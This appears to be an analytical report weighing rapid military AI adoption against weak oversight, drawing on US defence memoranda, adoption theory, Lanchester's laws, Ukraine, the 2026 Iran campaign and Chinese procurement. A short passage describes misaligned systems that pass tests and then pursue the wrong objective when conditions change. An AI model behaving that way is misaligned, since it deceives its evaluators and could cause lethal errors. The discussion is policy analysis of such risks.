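# Fast and Slow Adoption of AI in Defence: Comparing the Risks of Weak Oversight and of Falling Behind

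## The two risks and what is being compared

In an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the American armed forces to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) faster and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense. An AI system is aligned when it pursues the objective its developers and operators intended.

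Hegseth was ranking two dangers that any state with armed forces now faces. A state that adopts AI later than its rivals may no longer be able to deter them, or may lose when it fights. But it may shoot down its own aircraft, bomb the wrong building or start a war by accident if it adopts AI before anyone has tested it properly. Governments disagree about which danger is worse. Even a state with no leading AI company of its own has to decide how soon to buy AI and how much to check it first.

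### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". Much of the plan consists of seven "pace-setting projects". Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new tactics, Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for managing battles, and Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation. Two concern intelligence. The Pentagon wants Open Arsenal to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years, and Project Grant to use AI to make deterrence more flexible. The remaining two are for the whole workforce. GenAI.mil gives commercial models to about three million military and civilian staff, and Enterprise Agents will produce a standard method for building agents that do administrative work. Each project has a single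 leader who reports progress monthly, and each had six months to show users a first result.

Other orders change the rules for everything the Pentagon buys. Hegseth wants the newest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, which are set by the department's own policy rather than by an act of Congress. His list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, which measures whether a system works and how it fails under conditions like those of its intended use.

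He also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Under these terms, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general (Defense One, 2026). The memorandum also excludes models whose makers forbid some lawful military uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the administration barred it from government systems, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, Holland & Knight lawyers advising contractors expect continuing tension between the new terms and the safety rules that AI companies usually attach to their products.

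Hegseth does not estimate either risk in the public text. He gives no probability that the US will lose a war because of delay, no number of accidents that he would accept, and no evidence that the first danger is larger than the second. He mentions a classified annex, but only as a list of further initiatives to speed up. He did ask for metrics on how quickly units deploy a system, how long each cycle of improvement takes, how many people use it, and how it affects the mission. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that such a scheme rewards the rate of adoption instead of reliability. That is slightly too strong, since a tool that often fails should do badly on mission impact, but none of the metrics counts errors or near misses.

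The services have followed. In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) released a strategy that shifts its Data and AI Board from risk management to "aggressive barrier removal" and asks testers to gather enough evidence for a quick decision instead of completing an exhaustive checklist. In July, a month after President Trump issued a wider memorandum on AI in national security, Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao signed a Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence. According to The Decoder, the Navy's strategy repeats Hegseth's judgement that slowness is the greater risk. Its goals include pushing decisions about risk "to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that Cao also ordered an AI War Council, which will approve in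 advance how the rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment may change in wartime.

### Where the argument comes from

Americans had been having this argument for at least eight years. In May 2018 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Technology Roulette*, a warning by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Danzig accepted that the US has good reasons to want better technology than its adversaries, but denied that superiority is the same as security. Superiority helps deter deliberate attacks but does nothing to prevent mistakes, and "error is as important as malevolence," he said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018). New military technology also spreads quickly to other states, whose safety standards may be lower and less well funded, so each advance adds to the number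 of complex, opaque systems that can interact in ways nobody planned. Danzig concluded that progress towards superiority should be expected to raise the risk of losing control, and that keeping a human "in the loop" offers little protection and will offer less over time.

Part of Danzig's reasoning resembles what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Mathematical studies of the problem use race models, in which competitors trade safety for speed. Danzig wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, to design systems so that people can recover from failures, and to work with opponents on shared controls and agreed ways of reporting accidents.

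The best-known statement of the opposite worry came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was its vice chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They feared that AI tools would be weapons of first resort in future conflicts, and that no force could defend against them without using AI throughout its own ranks. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and saw a shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle.

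Danzig was not asking the US to stop, and the commission wanted it to use AI responsibly, so their positions overlap more than their tone suggests. They differ on which danger they think is neglected. Danzig also claimed that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control. This bears directly on Hegseth's ranking of the two risks, because if Danzig was right, nobody can be confident which is larger.

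### Adoption, oversight and alignment

Adoption means putting AI into regular use across a force, with the data, training and doctrine it needs. It is different from inventing or buying AI. An adoption lag is the time by which one force trails another in the regular use of a comparable capability. In *AI Is Already at War*, Michèle Flournoy (2023), a former senior Pentagon official who has advised AI defence companies, wrote that the US may lead the world in AI research while its government still struggles to adopt the results at scale. She blamed too few technical experts, unfinished data systems and inflexible budgets.

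Oversight covers all the checks on a system before and during use: law, policy review, test and evaluation, human approval, monitoring and outside audit. Hegseth's phrase "imperfect alignment" describes only some of the problems those checks are meant to catch. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper that quotes his sentence and calls the urgency behind it appropriate, distinguishes three kinds of problem. A system may be unreliable, as in 1991, when a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let an Iraqi Scud through and 28 American soldiers died. An adversary may corrupt a system. Or a system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues an objective other than the one its developers or operators intended.

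Improving a targeting system's capability reduces mistakes if the system is merely unreliable, but if it is misaligned and has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version will find more of them. A misaligned system may also pass its tests, because the wrong objective can produce the right behavior until conditions change. For that reason, CNAS expects alignment to matter more as models improve, even for a government willing to accept considerable risk. The sensible comparison is therefore broader than Hegseth's wording. It is between the risk of an adoption lag and the risk of weak oversight, and misalignment is one of several ways a weakly checked system can fail.

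### Three uses of military AI

Hegseth applied his ranking to all military AI at once. The risks differ a great deal from one use to another.

Office and planning tools are the most common. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, and that a Navy program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Other tools predict when an aircraft will need maintenance or estimate what an extra squadron would cost. When such a tool is wrong, the result is usually a bad report or a wasted spare part, and staff often have time to notice. The harm comes mostly from scale, as when thousands of people rely on the same faulty answer, or when staff give a quickly drafted plan too little scrutiny.

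A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, while a person formally decides. The US military reportedly used Claude for target analysis and strike planning during the 2026 war with Iran. Errors in this kind of work can kill people. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that errors from outdated data, sabotage or misalignment can carry straight into a decision to use force, even though a human is formally in control. One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

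An autonomous weapon system removes even the formal human decision about each target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a directive issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement. People still use the term "autonomous weapon" loosely, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a serious gap now that the Pentagon is putting more AI into weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports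 that an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it. If an autonomous weapon is faulty, no human decision comes between the error and its effect, and every copy of the software may make the same error on the same day.

The harm from delay also varies across these uses. A headquarters that gets its writing assistant three months late loses some staff time, but a unit that meets drone swarms without a defence quick enough to stop them may lose the battle. The most dangerous uses of AI can therefore also be the ones where delay does the most harm, so a ranking of the two risks that is sound for office software is a poor guide to weapons.

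### Pace and oversight are separate variables

Pace is how quickly a force puts AI into regular use, and oversight is how well it checks what it uses. A force can adopt AI quickly or slowly, with strong or weak oversight in either case, although people often discuss the choice as a single trade-off between speed and safety.

A force can adopt AI quickly and with checks by giving its planners a new model within weeks without authorising the model to carry out the plans. According to CNAS, organisations generally already limit planning systems this way and keep systems that assist with cyber operations in closed test environments under human supervision.

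Claude's role in targeting is the closest public example of fast and unchecked adoption. Palantir has reportedly built Claude into its decision-support system, Maven Smart System, and IAPS warns that commercial models in such systems may not have been tested enough for security and reliability. Outsiders cannot see what tests the military ran in private, so it is uncertain whether the adoption was in fact unchecked.

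The United States has adopted autonomous drones slowly and with checks. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy has governed them for more than a decade, and in 2026 the Carnegie Endowment chose them as its case study of the barriers that slow the US military's adoption of AI.

Adoption can be both slow and unchecked, as a case from conventional software shows. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* (2024) discusses the ship's navigation software in an analysis of how flaws in military procurement and software development contribute to accidents. A military can spend years on contracts and specifications without finding out how a crew will use a control screen in a crowded strait.

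Much of the delay in military AI has nothing to do with oversight. Flournoy complained that a critical tool that appears in 2023 may have to wait for the 2025 budget. That wait adds no safety, and Congress could shorten it without removing any tests. Some forms of oversight even speed adoption. Flournoy called for more testers and shared test platforms, the lack of which delays programs, and she argued that one bad failure on the battlefield could lead soldiers to distrust AI and lawmakers to suspend it. She called the goal "responsible speed". Hegseth's list of blockers combines delays unrelated to oversight, such as hiring and contracting, with delays from test and evaluation.

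Even after a force removes useless delays, speed and testing still conflict. If a proper evaluation of a frontier model takes three months, it will not fit within Hegseth's 30 days, so either the test must be cut back or the deadline extended. Some people would respond with pacing, a deliberate limit on the speed of AI development or deployment so that safety work can keep up, but a state that slows down alone takes on the lag that Hegseth fears. For each check on each use of AI, the comparison is between the expected loss from the extra lag the check causes and the expected loss from the failures it would prevent. Each expected loss is a probability multiplied by the harm that would follow.

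## How slow adoption turns into military disadvantage

A force that adopts AI a year later than its rival suffers only if the gap slows its decisions, leaves it with weapons it cannot use, or encourages the rival to attack. Lags range from having none of these effects to having all of them, so any estimate of the expected loss from delay has to trace how the delay would lead to harm.

### From delay to loss

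In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, former Pentagon officials Plumb and Horowitz (2025) write that AI tools let a military interpret and act on large amounts of intelligence as it arrives, which makes decisions faster and more accurate. The value of that speed depends on the opponent. Suppose an enemy moves its missile launchers every four hours. A headquarters that needs six hours to find one, confirm it and assign an aircraft will keep bombing sites the launchers have left. Cutting the time to three hours solves the problem, but cutting it from three to two gains much less. A lag in decision speed does the most harm when it leaves a force too slow to act before the situation changes.

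Delay also reduces the number of drones and other uncrewed systems that a force can use. Most depend on a radio link to a pilot, which jamming can cut. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations. Without AI that can keep track of a target after a drone loses contact, a force may own thousands of drones but get little use from them.

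Cyber defenders need to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. If an attacker's AI can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack in a day, and the defender's staff need two weeks to install the fix everywhere, each flaw leaves the defender open to attack for 13 days. AI can also speed up the repairs, but only for a force that already uses it on its own networks. Armed forces keep most intrusions secret, so this step is the hardest to check from public evidence.

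Starting late also delays learning. In 2024, during the US Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthi militants, a warship captain put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat, according to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. The Navy had the update but had not provided the training and doctrine that would have let the captain trust it. Several expensive American drones performed badly early in the war in Ukraine, and the companies that recovered did so by testing and changing their products at the front. The clearest evidence of the harm such delays can do comes from older technology. US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand mines, and Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of delays of several years.

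The largest possible loss is a failure of deterrence. A rival considering an attack weighs its chance of winning against the losses it expects from the war. Suppose it values the prize at 100 and expects losses of 40 whether or not it wins. Attacking is then worthwhile only if it puts its chance of winning above 40%. A lag in AI adoption that raises its estimate from 35% to 45% removes the deterrent, while one that raises it from 10% to 20% leaves the rival deterred. The harm from a lag therefore depends on how far below the threshold the rival's estimate was to begin with.

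The harm here depends on the rival's estimate of the lag, which may be wrong. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that outsiders can watch a navy build an aircraft carrier but cannot easily measure its progress in AI, so governments tend to assume the worst about each other. A lag that no outsider can see may do no harm until fighting starts.

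### Who gains from an innovation

Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some states gain from a military innovation and others, sometimes including its inventor, do not. Adopting an innovation takes money and organisational change. The money needed depends on the unit price and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The difficulty of the organisational change depends on how far a force must change what it regards as its main task, and on whose status the change threatens. An innovation that is cheap and fits existing habits spreads quickly, so its first user has only a short lead. An expensive one favours rich states. One that requires deep reorganisation can change the ranking of military powers, because the leading force usually has the most invested in the old way of fighting.

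The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals, the world's best at using battleships, saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union knew this was the right approach, but tried for decades to copy it and failed. In the mid-19th century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly. Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft in 1940, but only Germany had combined them into blitzkrieg.

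According to Horowitz, military AI will spread fast and early adopters will gain little if military uses stay close to commercial ones. Early adopters will keep their lead for longer if the important uses depend on secret military research or on computing power that few can afford. He thought software that coordinates a whole battle might be one of these uses, because it has no obvious civilian counterpart. Maven has since given some reason to doubt this, because part of its speed comes from a commercial model.

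Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that spreading a technology widely matters more than inventing it or having it first. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply this to general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, keep improving and change the other technologies around them. They expect such technologies to strengthen armed forces only after a long delay, through many small improvements and higher industrial output. Militaries that can draw on a broad civilian base of engineers and suppliers should benefit most.

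Ding and Dafoe's test case is electricity. Russia's forces had good electric mines, and in 1904 they pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia had few trained electricians and no leading electrical company, and in 1914 one of its two main armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. German forces could listen to Russian marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men. Russia's best submarines were as good as any foreign rival's, which suggests that a generally backward economy or a conservative officer corps does not fully explain why it lagged in electricity. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single case.

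They also dispute the idea that commercial technology levels the balance of power. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as having a technology. A country can copy an algorithm in minutes, but it may need a generation to train people throughout its army to use it.

Electrical technologies were adopted very slowly. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but American factories did not feel their full effect until the 1920s. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. On the same timetable, AI's largest military effects would arrive around the 2050s. That estimate now looks too slow, given how quickly staff took up GenAI.mil, though logins are a weak measure of adoption. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that fewer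 than half of the Pentagon's employees were using AI in June 2026, and that it was unclear whether the work they produced with it was any good.

If Ding is right, Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models addresses a minor part of the problem. Getting a model in 30 days instead of 90 matters little if most units have no usable data and nobody trained to work with it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) likewise argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the outcome of competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability. They add that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects.

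### What an edge is worth in battle

Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of how a technical edge affects a fight. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published it during the First World War. Each side loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units still fighting multiplied by the effectiveness of each one. If A and B are the numbers left on the two sides, and a and b are their effectiveness per unit, then:

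dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. Suppose two forces of 100 units each fight, and A's units are twice as effective as B's (a = 2, b = 1). The constant is 2 × 100² − 100² = 10,000. When B has no units left, 2A² = 10,000, so A has √5,000 units left, or about 71. If A's units are only 10% more effective, the constant is 1,000. Then 1.1A² = 1,000, and A finishes with about 30 units.

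The weaker side loses everything in both battles, even though it was nearly equal in the second. But in the second battle the winner loses 70 units instead of 29 and takes almost three times as long to win. Numbers also count for more than quality, because the law squares them. B needs 141 units to fight to a draw against a force twice as effective, and only 105 against one that is 10% more effective.

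| A's edge per unit | A's survivors, square law | A's survivors, linear law | Units B needs for a draw, square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 9 | 105 |
| 50% | 58 | 33 | 122 |
| 100% | 71 | 50 | 141 |

The square law assumes that every unit can see and hit every enemy unit, and that it switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the last one. It also assumes that effectiveness stays constant, that nobody hides, retreats, runs out of ammunition or receives reinforcements, and that the fight goes on until one side has nothing left. Real battles break all of these assumptions. Commanders usually withdraw long before they lose everything, terrain keeps much of a force out of range, and opponents change their tactics. When units fire into an area without aiming, or meet one at a time in a narrow space, Lanchester's linear law fits better and predicts fewer survivors, as the table shows.

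The law also cannot be used to calculate how large an edge a given lag produces, because that depends on how fast AI raises effectiveness, and there is no good estimate of this for a whole force. If effectiveness rose by 10% a year, a one-year lag would give the rival the 10% edge above. A three-month lag would give it about 2.4%, which the slower side could cancel with one or two extra units per hundred. If effectiveness doubled every year, cancelling a three-month lag would take about nine extra units per hundred. Short delays for testing therefore create little disadvantage if battlefield progress is gradual, but a large one if it is very fast or if a new capability makes the old ones useless.

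### AI guidance on Ukrainian drones

One of the few measured effects of AI in combat comes from Ukraine. Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, Ukraine would need 100 drones with AI navigation to reach 75 targets, or 500 without it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies guidance modules for $300 each, so equipping 100 drones would cost $30,000 and reduce the number needed by 400.

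That is a far bigger edge than anything in the table, but it applies to only one step of an attack, which is reaching the target. The precision of these strikes remains low, so a drone that reaches its target may still fail to destroy it. The AI involved is also modest. In its most common form, when jamming cuts the link, it keeps the drone flying towards a target that the pilot has already chosen. Every system still needs at least one pilot, and in January 2026 The Fourth Law's own chief executive called the state of drone swarming "overstated".

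A force without such guidance can still beat jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, as growing numbers do in Ukraine. Jammers cannot block the cable, and although it ties the drone to its operator, it needs no AI. The disadvantage of lagging in AI guidance is therefore the difference between AI and the next best solution, which is smaller than the jump from 15% to 75%.

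### Tempo in the Iran campaign

The United States tested fast targeting on a much larger scale after 28 February 2026, when it and Israel attacked Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry put that at more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets.

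Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It then identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested a route and a weapon. After an attack it could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Tech Brew reports that identifying targets took about 2,000 analysts in 2003 and apparently about 20 people in this war. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the system could process each day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

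US forces never came close to striking 5,000 targets a day, and averaged about 340 over the 38 days. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after the tenth day, because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest and the original target list was running out. The first day's targets came from a list that US Central Command had kept since long before the war, although AI may have updated and ranked it. For most of the campaign, a force limited to the older software's 1,000 targets a day could apparently have dropped as many bombs. The extra speed would have helped mainly against moving targets.

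AI probably did help the United States in the Iran war. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude were reducing Iran's ability to strike back. Iranian launches fell sharply after the first four days, though CSIS notes that strikes on Iran's leaders and a deliberate effort to save missiles may also have contributed. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) reports that the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said more than 80% of Iran's missile facilities were gone, but that Iran kept launching attacks throughout the war.

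The strategic results were much poorer. Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed with cheap drones and missiles. A preliminary deal in June promised to reopen the strait and left Iran's nuclear program for later talks, according to Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026), in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*. Ynet's *'More powerful than any nuke'* (2026) reported that US intelligence believed Iran had gained leverage by proving it could block the strait. *The Iran peace deal expires — and the conflict enters a dangerous phase* (MacCammon, 2026) described a standoff by August with no agreement left to contain it. In November, commercial traffic through the strait was still about 65% below its prewar level, according to Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026).

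The war showed that a large lead in AI targeting was not enough to win against a much weaker state. The tempo may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many more missiles Iran would have fired at a slower opponent. In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), the airpower analysts Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco blame a different lag. The US had planned for a war of destruction and had few of the cheap drones, interceptors and mobile air defences needed to protect ships close to the Iranian coast. On their account, Iran was ahead in the kind of weapon that decided the outcome. The war also showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

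### States without leading AI companies

Middle powers such as Australia, Canada and many European countries have money but small populations or expensive labour, and their armed forces struggle to recruit. Horowitz therefore expected them to find machines that replace soldiers especially attractive. By the same reasoning, they have the most to lose from falling behind in military AI, since they cannot make up for lower quality with larger numbers.

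But they would depend on foreign suppliers for much of what they adopt. Russia before 1914 bought high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad, and its industry could not make them when the war cut off imports. A modern state could lose access to a model because of a war, a foreign government's decision or a company's terms of use. When the US administration fell out with Anthropic, the Pentagon cleared seven more suppliers for its most secret networks. A smaller country that had built its planning around one foreign model might have no replacement ready.

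Slow adoption can also make it harder for a country to fight alongside its allies. NATO bought a version of Maven for its own command in 2025, and Britain's Strategic Defence Review that year called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. An ally whose systems cannot join such a network has to pass on targets by slower means, and a coalition commander in a hurry may leave that ally out of the plan. Joining avoids this problem but makes the ally more dependent on American software.

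A military that gets weapons from abroad still has to do the work of adopting them. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine should receive F-16 fighters, and pilots began training soon afterwards. The first aircraft arrived in August 2024, and several more months passed before Ukraine could fly them consistently.

Ukraine's drones are a more encouraging precedent. The country has no leading AI company, and its forces still rely on Western cloud services and on Chinese components that it has spent years trying to replace. Yet it became one of the world's top drone producers, and the Pentagon asked for its help against Iranian drones after turning down an earlier offer. This fits Ding and Dafoe's view that having many competent engineers who can adapt general models to particular military jobs matters more than having a few star researchers.

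### Whether late adopters can catch up

A late adopter that can copy what works avoids some of the harm from delay. Prussia's rivals reorganised their armies after seeing its success, and software is easier to copy than an army. The American LUCAS attack drone is a copy of Iran's Shahed. But Bremer and Grieco note that a $30 million contract for LUCAS produces only hundreds of drones, while Iran makes tens of thousands. The US copied the design long before it could match Iran's production capacity. Waiting is a reasonable strategy only if a force prepares its people, data and industry in the meantime.

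A country that adopts AI late also needs enough time to catch up. Ukrainian commanders at first resisted small drones flown through a video headset, but the war lasted long enough for them to see the results and change their minds. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. Steckler warns that a war with a rival that already uses AI throughout its forces might not allow such a period. Political resistance and budget delays would probably disappear within weeks, but urgency alone would not fix shortages of batteries, chips and rare earth minerals.

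Early adopters can also end up with equipment that is soon obsolete. This is a good argument against stockpiling today's drones, since a new method of jamming could make them useless within months. It is a weaker argument against starting early on data, training and procedures. Maven began in 2017 as a tool for searching drone video, and the Pentagon could later add frontier models to it without starting again. If this early work stays useful as models are replaced, a force can safely skip several model releases, but it would be risky to delay training its staff.

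Rivals will also find counters. Russian and Ukrainian troops use inflatable and plywood decoys, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data. Such counters shorten any lead, which reduces the reward for being first, but they also put a force that adapts slowly at a disadvantage. An army that fields its first guided drones after its opponent has spent two years learning to deceive them will have a much lower success rate than the 70–80% that Ukraine's reached.

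## How governments judge whether they are behind

Officials who say their country is "behind" in military AI may be comparing the best model each country has, the best model its forces are allowed to use, how many of its units use AI regularly, or how well those units perform in combat. A country can lead on one of these measures and trail on another.

### Four meanings of "behind"

At the start of December 2026, the best publicly available model was Claude Fable 5.2, made by the American company Anthropic, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* But the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it expected to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by then. A federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September,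 according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had lost an earlier, separate case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Ordinary subscribers could therefore use a model that American officers planning air strikes were not supposed to use.

The ban may have reduced US forces' capability only slightly, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place in October on the general index kept by the research group Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But approving a substitute takes time. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months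 of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The approval covered only unclassified work, including sensitive data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Even a military has trouble counting how many of its own people use AI. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June. But in September a deputy undersecretary of defence said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about 500,000 of them used AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported another senior official's higher figure for a single week. More people cannot use a platform in one week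 than have ever used it, so the two officials were probably counting different things. The 80,000 users reported for the platform's launch are doubtful too, since the undersecretary gave that number for people who used older, in-house tools when the second Trump administration began. None of these counts shows whether any unit has changed how it works.

Ranking countries by combat experience gives a different order again. Ukraine has no leading AI company, yet it has probably flown more AI-guided drones through enemy jamming than the United States or China. American forces have used AI-assisted targeting on a very large scale in Iran, where air defences were weak. China has excellent AI models but has not fought a war in more than four decades.

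### What China's armed forces ask for

Much of the public evidence on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes from what they try to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests in a larger set of procurement documents using keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

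The study focuses on requests about command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. The PLA wanted software to predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. It repeatedly asked for ways to detect American ships and submarines and to counter American satellites. Other requests covered deepfakes, tools to recognise people by their face or walk, and software to recover deleted data from phones. Budgets were mostly small, and many contracts allowed only three to six months, which suggests the PLA was trying out many ideas cheaply and expected some to fail.

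A request shows only that some office wanted something. It leads to adoption only if a company wins the contract and delivers a product, the product works, the PLA buys enough of it, and units train with it. If half of the remaining projects passed each of those five steps, about 280 of 9,000 requests would end in regular use. If 80% passed each step, about 2,950 would. Nobody outside the PLA knows the real rates, and Probasco and colleagues state that their documents do not show which projects succeeded.

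The total could overstate or understate how much AI the PLA is seeking. CSET counted any request that might involve AI, including some for collecting or labelling data, so many of the 9,000 are not for AI systems in the usual sense. But the sample contains no classified documents and no major weapons, and the PLA's most advanced projects are probably secret. Outsiders cannot check how CSET interpreted individual requests, because the documents are no longer online and CSET withholds references to them, which it considers too sensitive to release.

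Contract awards are one step closer to adoption. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years and found 1,560 different winners, only 338 of which had won more than once. State-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA still led. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in Chinese military procurement records from 2020. The researchers drew the two totals from different kinds of records, so the difference between them is not reliable evidence of rapid growth.

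Chinese forces are clearly interested in commercial language models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on CSET's research, goes further and describes the PLA as "actively adopting" such models. Its evidence is also procurement documents, so "actively seeking" would be safer.

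### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese military writers are less confident about AI than the military's procurement suggests. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, analysed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it, so other parts of the force could not use it to train AI systems. Others wrote that the services shared data badly, that exercises were a poor substitute for combat data, and that testing standards were too weak. Many did not trust AI systems enough to rely on them in war, and feared that errors could kill civilians or start a conflict.

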